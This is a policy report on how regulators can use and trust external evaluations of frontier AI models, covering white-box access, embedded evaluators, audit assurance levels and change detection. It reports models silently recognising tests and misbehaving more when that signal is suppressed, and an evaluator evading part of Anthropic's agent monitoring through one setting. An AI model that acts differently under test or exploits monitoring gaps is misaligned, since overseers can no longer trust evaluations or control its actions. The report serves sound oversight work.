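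Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on the evaluator's own examples. It can draw out abilities that the model doesn't show when asked, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do than prompting alone. It can also lead the evaluator to overestimate the model's abilities, since the examples may teach it something new. To guard against this, the evaluator can use examples that show the format of a full answer but contain none of the dangerous knowledge. If customers can fine-tune the model, the evaluator should also check whether it still refuses the same requests after fine-tuning.

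Token probabilities save a great deal of sampling. The probability of a particular answer of *k* tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

*P*(answer) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*k*</sub>

If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose in one answer out of 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester could instead calculate the probability from a single request that returned the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). This works for short, fixed answers such as a number or a "yes", but works badly for a page of instructions, because the model could word them in countless ways.

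The deepest methods use activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer. In a simple version, the evaluator runs the model on many prompts that look like tests and many that look like real use, and subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The result is a direction *v* that roughly stands for "this is a test". The evaluator can then measure how strongly the activations *h* for a new prompt point that way, or weaken the signal while the model is working:

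*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

where α sets the strength of the change. Researchers call the measurement a probe and the intervention steering. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic's internal analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed such signals in that model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

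| Access | Claims it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version with reduced safeguards | Capability; behaviour, through comparison with the public version | Whether the two versions differ in other ways |
| Full reasoning | Behaviour; capability, by separating refusal from failure | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Fine-tuning | Capability; behaviour, if customers can fine-tune | Whether training revealed the ability or taught it |
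| Token probabilities | Capability and behaviour; training data, through membership inference | Answers with many possible wordings |
| Activations and steering | Behaviour; capability, if the model is holding back | Whether the evaluator looked for the right thing |
| Systems, records and staff | Security; identity; training data; how safeguards work in practice | Whatever the company has not recorded or shown |

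Only the last row gives much evidence on security, because a regulator cannot tell from a model's weights who else has a copy.

### What inspection of the weights cannot yet show

An evaluator with access to a model's weights has to choose something to look for, such as deception, and build a probe for it, because the weights can't be read as a list of the model's abilities. The probe won't reveal a danger the evaluator didn't think of. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes more than a dozen techniques for examining a model's internals.

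They expect direct inspection to reveal "latent harmful capabilities independent of deployment", meaning dangers that exist whatever product the model is used in. That is too optimistic as a general claim. A model needs an internal representation of lying to follow the plot of a detective novel, so finding one doesn't show that the model will lie to a patient. Its behavior also depends on its instructions, its tools and the conversation.

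The measurements are also hard to check. Anthropic measured unspoken test awareness at 6.5% with its probes and at 16% with another method, which translates activations into words. Apollo Research rightly cites both figures as evidence that models notice tests silently, but nobody knows the true rate, so nobody can say which method is closer to it. The difference may also come partly from the tests used. Steering results are hard to interpret too, because steering may damage the model in ways unrelated to test awareness. Evaluators can control for this by pushing the activations equally far in a random direction. If the model misbehaves just as much, the damage probably explains the result.

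An inspection needs the most careful interpretation when it finds no backdoors. Evaluators can estimate how often their method misses them by planting known backdoors in copies of the model and asking colleagues who don't know the triggers to find them. If the colleagues find eight of ten, the regulator still can't report that the model has no backdoors, but it can report that figure, with the warning that a backdoor somebody tried hard to hide may be harder to find.

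### Evaluators inside the company

Many of the failures that worried regulators in the summer of 2026 happened during companies' own tests, before an outside evaluator would normally receive a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining the final version before release isn't enough, because a model may cause harm while the company is using it internally, much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, and the model may recognise the final tests.

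Embedded evaluation is meant to fill this gap. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines it as giving qualified external evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation so that they can assess systemic risks over an extended period. For example, evaluators can ask an engineer why an alarm didn't go off and then inspect the alarm themselves.

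*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI, describes the first two attempts at such assessments. In March 2026, one person from METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get around part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's traffic, which made the system much less likely to check that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An assessor could not have found it by sending questions through an API, however many they sent.

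The second attempt was less satisfactory. METR and Redwood Research, another US safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, which shows that evaluators can work on site and still depend on the records a company selects. There were also so many records that the two groups had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

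### The terms that evaluators want

In the GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with three subjects: how a company monitors its internal agents, what the agents are allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended from training onwards. The evaluators would have the same access as staff who do similar work, and the company would have to give reasons for refusing a request. The assessment would be continuous because the company keeps changing its models and systems. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, take serious unresolved problems to the company's board, and go to a government body if that failed.

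The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. The letter has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public. It also says that companies should not sue over unflattering findings, and that such findings should not put the evaluators' funding at risk. The letter treats embedding as an addition to public transparency and to wider access for independent researchers.

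Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluations around the company's own safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or falsify. This gives the public a clear result, for example that monitoring does or doesn't cover all internal agents. However, a company can avoid an awkward subject by making no claims about it. Apollo's separate proposal for assessing training runs would partly address this problem. Apollo would examine intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the company responded to warning signs.

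| | GovAI's recommendation | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of staff who assess similar risks | Equal to that of highly privileged staff, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits |
| Duration | Continuous | Not specified | Four months |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |

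Companies have accepted the idea more readily than the details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators (quoted in Charnock and colleagues) and promised an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised employee-like access too. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

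Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The team will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or that of their successors. This is far more than one person could do in three weeks, but most employees stay longer than four months. For a foreign government, the most useful term is Apollo's right to say publicly what it could and couldn't examine. The government won't take part in the evaluation, so it needs this information to tell whether Apollo looked for a problem and found none, or didn't look.

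To ease companies' fears for their reputation, the GovAI paper mentions exit clauses that could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such clauses would make the reports much less useful, because if companies withdrew after bad findings, the public would see mostly good ones. A government that relies on these reports should ask whether the agreement has an exit clause and how many assessments ended without a report.

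### Plans in Europe

The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's questions are practical:

- Should evaluators be able to reach internal-only models, training data, logs of internal use, monitoring systems and incident records, and should they hear in advance about new training methods?
- Should they stay continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals?
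- How can they widen the scope of the work after it has begun, and who settles disputes about it?
- What may they publish about their terms, methods and findings, including any access the company refused?
- On what grounds may a provider redact or delay a report, for how long, and must the report say whether the missing parts affect its conclusions?

The answers to the last two questions matter most to governments that are not taking part in the evaluation. A sensible rule would give the provider a few weeks to mark trade secrets and dangerous details for deletion, and let the evaluators state whether the deletions change the result. If the provider refuses a request for access, the evaluators could refer it to the AI Office, which can use its own powers if it thinks the refusal unreasonable. Continuous evaluation is probably best for companies that change their systems every week, although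 a small team might learn more from two unannounced months on site than from a permanent post it doesn't have time to staff.

Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that on 1 December Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea of a Frontier AI Safety Team made up of EU experts. The experts could join the work while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop development if necessary. The idea is part of an initiative that Hungary began in October with an informal discussion paper. Tanács thinks that companies' voluntary commitments aren't enough.

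Unlike voluntary evaluators, such a team could act on its findings. But the AI Act largely excludes development and testing before release, so the EU would probably need new legislation. European law alone also wouldn't give inspectors access to a laboratory in California. Engineers might also be more careful about what they tell the experts if the team could stop their project. It might work better for the team to report to the Commission, which would then decide whether to intervene.

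The developer's home government could also block access. The US order of June 2026 would presumably have denied a European evaluator access even in Anthropic's own office. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for foreign inspectors. States must agree to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns, partly to protect industrial secrets, and inspectors visit only agreed points in a facility. Giving the host state a veto over inspectors is a serious concession, but it would be better than having no inspectors.

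### Theft, leaks and scarce staff

The most detailed account of the security risks comes from the think tank RUSI. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- a way around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
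- access that continues after it should have ended

One paper rates each risk for six types of access, from ordinary queries to training data and computing infrastructure. This is more useful than a general warning about security because a company can no longer refuse all access on the ground that one type is dangerous.

Google funded the framework by Hurel and colleagues, and staff from leading AI companies took part in the workshops behind it. Google would have to open its own models under such a framework, so it has an interest in strict controls on evaluators, though the framework does assign some of the duties to developers. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, so officials would have to adapt it. For instance, a confidentiality contract may conflict with a ministry's duty to disclose documents or report a crime.

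Even limited access can reveal secrets, since an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from token probabilities. A version with reduced safeguards is dangerous if malicious people obtain it. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another, and embedded evaluators may also overhear information unrelated to their task. But a company's own engineers know more and can often move straight to a competitor. In the GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator bound by a strict waiting period might be the smaller risk.

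Written findings create legal risks for the companies being evaluated. A US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could demand an embedded evaluator's report in the same way. While the scheme is voluntary, this risk puts participating companies at a disadvantage. A legal duty on all companies to take part would remove that disadvantage.

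Staff may be the tightest limit. Apollo's pilot will take 24 person-months at one company. If the AI Office put six people into each of five companies, it would need 30 of the 36 people who worked in its unit for evaluating advanced models when its powers began. A small country couldn't staff even one such team, and every evaluator who works inside a company has less time for ordinary tests of other models.

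#### Dependence on the company

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to see problems as the staff do, and may hope to be invited back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation. The standard's employment check also misses pending job offers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes staff moving between the companies, the evaluators and the foundations that fund them. It also remarks that embedding evaluators in companies borrows from the use of resident inspectors at US nuclear plants.

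Those inspectors work for a public regulator, and the plant can't decline to renew their contract. Most evaluators embedded in AI companies are there by agreement, which the company can decline to renew. A government inspector would be safer from that pressure but could still be tempted by a company salary several times higher. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from certain banks they supervised. A similar rule and regular rotation between companies would suit AI inspectors, though neither would remove the problem. METR's finding at Anthropic shows that an invited evaluator can report a serious flaw, though this is easier when the company has asked for flaws in advance.

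### Rooms, remote access and staged permissions

Other industries have solved much of the practical problem of showing secrets to outsiders. Banks inspected by the European Central Bank provide a lockable room with workstations and read-only access to their systems. In US patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer without taking copies, and the parties log every visit. An AI company could give assessors similar access to its filters, monitoring tools and test records. A Californian provider with an office in Dublin could install a terminal there, which would save European officials the journey and might reassure those who worry about foreign entry rules.

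Evaluators can run white-box tests without copying the model's weights, through what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run any process they like on the model. For example, an evaluator might write a program that feeds in 2,000 hospital questions, reads the activations at one stage of the model and returns a probe's score for each question. The company runs the program on its own servers and sends back the scores.

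The company can also limit how much data leaves its systems. A model with 700 billion parameters takes up about 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If the evaluator's connection let out no more than one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model would take almost two years, while a year of written test results would fit into a few days' allowance. A cap like this does little against theft of smaller secrets, such as a filter's threshold, which takes up only a few bytes.

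With remote access, evaluators have to trust that the company ran the program on the right model and returned the real results. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that shield data from the machine's other users, may eventually help both sides. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought enclaves needed to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies could rely on them at scale. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in March 2025 that on-site evaluation was the preferred format but was not feasible at the time. METR was working inside Anthropic a year later, so the obstacle may have been companies' reluctance more than technology.

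Some protections for the company interfere with the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies monitor what embedded evaluators do and check material before it leaves. This would show the company what the evaluators suspect, so the Commission can have some logging disabled. Other governments would have to write such a limit into the agreement, perhaps by leaving the logs with a security officer who doesn't report to the model's developers.

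Evaluators' access can also expand in stages. Hurel and colleagues base their controls on familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning as if an intruder had already got in. In the hospital case, the health ministry's evaluators might begin with the public model and a version with reduced safeguards. If the chatbot failed more often on realistic cases than on artificial ones, they could ask for its full reasoning, and for activations only if the reasoning didn't explain the difference. Each account would close automatically on a set date. The provider would find it hard to call the next request unfounded, because the ministry could point to the result that led to it.

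## Relying on assessments made by others

Few governments could test every foreign model that their hospitals and ministries want to use, so most will have to rely partly on assessments made by others. These can save a small regulator months of work, but only if they apply to the model the regulator is assessing and the assessors were free to report unfavorable findings.

### Who produces the evidence

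Providers commission many outside assessments themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that make advanced models, says an outside assessor can confirm the company's own tests, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. Testing by different methods is the most useful to a regulator. An assessor who only confirms that the company followed its test plan won't find a danger the plan left out, and one who supplies expertise, such as a biologist who writes questions for the company's test, is helping the company more than checking it.

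The Forum acknowledges that exact reruns of a company's tests are expensive and may need infrastructure that the company can't safely share, while a document review covers how the company designed its safeguards, not how they hold up under stress. Assessors therefore tend to repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A regulator reading a commissioned report should check whether anyone outside the company repeated the results that came closest to the company's own danger threshold.

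In an independent audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, the auditor uses non-public information to check the company's claims about safety and security, and judges its practices against relevant standards. They think even the best current assessments of AI companies lack features that are normal in other industries. Auditors also have a well-known conflict of interest when the company they audit pays them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

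Another government's institute does not depend on the company for fees, but it answers to its own government and usually needs the company's goodwill to get access to the model.

### CAISI's agreements with five US developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to the US government's testing centre, CAISI, since 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them. CAISI may test these companies' models before and after release and do research with them. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That is still the latest public count.

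The evaluations mostly concern national security. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* mentions biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and agents that people might struggle to control. Developers often supply a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other parts of the US government can take part, in classified facilities if necessary. These conditions are good for finding out what a model can do, but the evaluations provide almost no evidence on whether a chatbot will tell an Estonian patient the right dose of a medicine.

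Foreign governments see little of the results anyway. The May announcement doesn't name the 40 or so models or describe the findings. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The centre was still assessing foreign models in September, when it assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.3. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

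The centre's independence is also in doubt. The White House pushed out one director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, reportedly because it was in a dispute with Anthropic. The next director resigned within months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, though others think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence. Foreign regulators have another reason to be cautious, because the White House also wants US companies to sell their models abroad.

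The agreements are voluntary, and companies can withdraw at any time. CAISI has no power to block a release. So when OpenAI releases a model that the centre has tested, a foreign buyer can't conclude that US officials thought it safe.

A separate US testing scheme is even harder for other governments to rely on. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. Developers are asked to give the government those models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them.

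CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration hadn't published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised the month before. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An ally might get a private briefing that could help its officials decide, but they could hardly defend a refusal in court if the score and threshold behind it were secret.

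### The AI Assurance Levels

A report may be called an audit whether the auditor spent a week reading company documents or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell how much the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The system has the stated properties, if the company's information is right | The peak of current practice; proposed baseline for advanced AI |
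| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the company | The same, with fewer assumptions, plus findings about the company's practices | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | More than at AAL-2, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
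| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods meant to withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The paper gives no percentages for these levels, and any would be hard to justify. If the paper is right that AAL-1 is the best auditors now achieve, a government that relies on someone else's audit, even a very good one, also relies on the company's honesty. For example, the company could leave an entire group of internal agents out of its records, and an AAL-1 auditor might never learn that they existed.

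A high assurance level also doesn't mean that the company did well. An auditor could do AAL-2 work and conclude that the company's security is terrible. The level applies only to the questions the auditor examined, so a regulator has to read the scope first. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, level, conclusions and reasoning in a standard form. The company and auditor could publish a shortened version and give the full text to boards, executives and sometimes regulators. A foreign regulator should ask for the full text, because the published version may omit reasons to doubt the result.

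Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could do such audits, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but the levels are still a sensible way to sort the evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company might advertise an AAL-1 audit of its cybersecurity to hospitals that wanted to know about medical errors.

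### Scoring the evaluators

A small regulator can't investigate every evaluator whose report it reads, so it would help if a larger authority did. The EU's AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* followed in October. To count as qualified and independent, an evaluator should know the subject, such as biology or hacking, have the skills to test a model for systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

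The participants were mostly positive but had questions and concerns. They wanted a clearer explanation of the scoring system and suggested ways to score financial and management independence. These scores are the most likely to be wrong. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from OpenAI is probably less dependent than one that earns 60%, but a client that provides 5% of the income may have just as much influence if it controls access to every new model. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

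The Office should also avoid adding the two scores. An evaluator with 90 points for expertise and 30 for independence has the same total as one with 60 for each, but a regulator has much more reason to worry about what the first evaluator left out. It would be better to set a minimum for each score and publish them separately.

The proposal covers evaluators that providers engage under the Code of Practice. The European Commission excluded from it the experts it may appoint for its own evaluations, who come under other rules. The Future of Life Institute (2026) criticised the draft of those rules in April because its look-back period was only 12 months and its criteria were narrow. The adopted text allows the Commission to look back further but doesn't require it to, and critics could still object to that.

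Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum says that AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators that work inside them, do other significant business with those evaluators, or make their payment depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, still has large gaps. It doesn't cover recent employment or past consulting, it requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns them but doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling them, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Disclosure would easily close several of these gaps, but evaluators with such ties still wouldn't be independent.

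Brundage and colleagues go further and want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Strict rules would leave fewer people to do the work, at least at first. To deal with this shortage, the think tank interface sensibly proposes making outside assessment the default and exempting a provider only if it has searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It also wants the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would give new organisations a reason to enter the field.

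### A checklist for using a result in another country

An honest and competent evaluation may still measure the wrong thing. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) include external validity, meaning that the result also holds outside the test, among the four qualities they want in an evaluation. Foreign regulators depend on this quality especially. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how, and why the method suits the purpose. Guidance from UK AISI adds the settings and scoring rules to this list, because two scores can't be compared without them.

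Suppose the Estonian health ministry is deciding on a hospital chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it receives the British institute's evaluation of the model's hacking ability, which includes a simulated attack on a company network. The ministry could ask seven questions about the evaluation.

| Question | Answer for the hospital chatbot |
|---|---|
| Is it the same model version? | The name matches, but the ministry has to compare the exact version tested with the one the supplier uses. |
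| Does it have the same safeguards? | Not necessarily. The results don't carry over directly to the version the public gets. |
| Does it cover the same languages and uses? | No. The tasks concern hacking, not patients or the Estonian language. |
| Did the evaluator disclose the method? | In part. The number of tasks, their levels of difficulty and the number of attempts at the network attack are public. |
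| What access did the provider grant and refuse? | The ministry should ask the institute what it requested from OpenAI and what it got. |
| Who paid? | The British government, though the institute relies on OpenAI for access to future models. |
| Who could edit the report? | The ministry should ask whether OpenAI could approve, delay or cut any of it. |

The evaluation is nearly useless for deciding whether the chatbot is safe for patients, but it is much more useful to Estonia's cybersecurity agency. GPT-5.5 sometimes completed the full network attack, so the agency knows that some version of the model can do this, whatever language its users speak. The agency can use this result without first settling every question in the table, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well its model attacks companies.

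A reassuring result, such as a failed attack, requires much better answers about the test, because the model may have refused or had too little computing time to show the ability, or OpenAI may have withheld a more capable version. Government institutes recognise part of this problem. According to points that UK AISI published for an international network of these institutes, evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, explain how they drew out the model's abilities, and report the uncertainty in their results.

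The ministry can also check another institute's score itself. If a foreign institute reports that a model answered 80% of 1,000 public medical questions correctly, the ministry can test the hospital's version on a random 100 of them. A score below about 72% would be hard to attribute to chance and would suggest that the version, settings or grading differ. This check takes a few days' work, but it doesn't show whether the questions were the right ones to ask.

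The ministry should count original tests rather than the reports that cite them. If five governments cite the same British evaluation, the ministry still has only one piece of evidence, and any mistake in that evaluation will appear in all five reports.

### How medicines regulators rely on one another

Small countries have used foreign reviews of medicines for decades. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidelines on good reliance practices distinguish reliance from recognition, which means accepting another authority's decision. A regulator that relies on another authority's assessment gives it significant weight but makes its own decision and takes responsibility for it.

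The UK's International Recognition Procedure, which began in January 2024, is closer to reliance than to recognition, despite its name. A company with an approval from a listed authority, such as those of the US, the EU, Japan or Singapore, submits that authority's assessment with its application. In simple cases, where the foreign approval is no more than two years old, the British regulator aims to decide within 60 days. Other applications can take 110 days, and the regulator can refuse any of them.

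A procedure like the one the WHO runs for medicines would suit many smaller states. The WHO assesses a medicine and inspects the factories itself. If the manufacturer agrees, national regulators then receive the detailed reports in confidence and aim to decide within 90 days. They must also confirm that the company is offering them essentially the same product that the WHO assessed.

Drug regulators in the US and the EU took years to trust each other's factory inspections. The two sides agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting them, but the US didn't finish assessing all the EU member states' inspectorates for human medicines until July 2019. Good regulators can also reach different decisions on much the same evidence. In June 2021, the US approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Six months later, the EU medicines agency's expert committee recommended refusing it because it wasn't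 convinced that the drug helped patients.

AI regulators could copy much of this. A provider that wants to sell in Estonia could let the British institute send its full report to the Estonian ministry in confidence, and the ministry would still make the decision. The ministry could also adapt the bridging study, a small local trial that some countries require before they accept foreign data on a medicine. For the chatbot, this might be 300 realistic questions in Estonian. If none produced a dangerous answer, the ministry could put the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers to such questions at about 1%, adding to what it had learned from tests in English.

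The comparison is much weaker on what happens after approval. A tablet has a fixed composition, and its maker generally needs a regulator's consent before changing it in an important way. An AI provider can change the model or its filters next month without asking anyone. Suppose each monthly update had a 10% chance of making an earlier test result misleading (an invented figure). The chance that the result still held after *k* updates would be

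0.9<sup>*k*</sup>

or 81% after two months and 8% after two years. The British rule of accepting recent foreign approvals works for a tablet because the tablet is still the same two years later. For a hosted chatbot, a two-year-old evaluation would probably be worthless, and even a 60-day review might end after the model had changed.

Medicines regulators also have common formats for trial data, long experience in judging trials, and the legal power to demand the data. AI institutes are still working out how to report their tests, and CAISSI can't compel a company to give it anything.

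### How foreign aviation authorities missed the fault in the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on one another even more. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the type, and other countries usually accept most of that work after limited checks of their own. They largely did so after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In its early safety analysis, Boeing assumed MCAS would move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training requirements group about the software. Pilots' manuals at US airlines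 did not mention MCAS. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the certification documents for the Boeing 737 MAX contained no evaluation of MCAS, its flight-control software, as a complete and integrated function. Foreign authorities had relied on the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. FAA certification therefore provided less independent checking than foreign authorities might have assumed.

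After the second crash, other authorities grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA. China did so on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, a day before the US. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020. The EU's aviation agency carried out its own test flights and did not clear it until January 2021, with some conditions of its own, including a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

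A provider can expand an AI agent's permissions after evaluators have finished testing it, just as Boeing made MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, more powerful after its early analysis. Evaluators may also test a model and its filters separately without examining how they work together. If evaluators rely on the provider's account of the model, a foreign regulator that accepts their report relies on it too.

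In other respects, an AI regulator is worse off than the aviation authorities were. The FAA had legal power over Boeing, and design changes to a certified aircraft generally need approval before passengers fly on it. No comparable US authority approves each update to GPT-5.5. Harm from a chatbot is also harder to notice than a plane crash, because doctors may never trace a patient's death to the chatbot's advice. But a hospital can test a chatbot on thousands of dangerous cases without risking anyone's life, and can stop using it within minutes.

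After the crashes, the EU's aviation agency still relied on others' assessments but examined more of the critical systems itself. The Estonian ministry could similarly use the British results on hacking and run its own tests of medical advice in Estonian. The provider would need to report every change to the model, its filters and its tools, so that ministry staff could decide which British results to drop and which of their own tests to repeat.

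## Checking that the model in service is the model that was assessed

A provider may change a model without reporting it, and its customers will rarely notice. After an update, the supplier of the Estonian hospital chatbot would still send requests to the same address under the same model name and still get fluent answers. The health ministry's test results could then apply to a model that patients no longer use.

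### Changes that customers can't see

A provider can alter every part of its service except the user's message. It can train the model further, rewrite the system instructions, or tighten a filter after somebody publishes a new jailbreak. It can save money through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits and may make the model less accurate. It can also serve different versions to different people, for example by releasing an update in the US before Europe or sending requests to a smaller model at busy times. Some sellers may do this to cheat customers. *KBF* (2026), which describes a way to detect this, gives the price gap between flagship and budget models as the motive.

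Changes a developer didn't intend can be just as serious. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered system instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A company can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about, so regulators need their own checks.

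### Comparing old answers with new ones

A tester can ask the service the same questions again, but the answers may be worded differently even if the model hasn't changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that allows for this. The tester collects answers from a reference version and from the service, then calculates whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

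For each pair of answers to the same question, the test counts the positions at which the text matches. If *S* is the average count, the distance between the piles is

*D* = *S*(old, old) + *S*(new, new) − 2 × *S*(old, new)

The distance *D* is close to zero if the new answers resemble the old ones as much as the old ones resemble each other. To find out how large *D* can get by chance, the tester mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *D*, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the service has changed.

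In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantization. The team then examined 31 services through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The team released its code and data.

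Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and the change in a model's accuracy on programming tasks. An alarm therefore doesn't show that the model has become worse, but it is a reason to run the safety tests again.

For Llama, an auditor can produce new reference answers at any time from the published weights. The weights of a closed model are secret, so the ministry has to collect its reference answers from the service during the assessment, and it can't collect more after an update. It would be sensible to store at least a hundred answers to each question and keep the questions secret.

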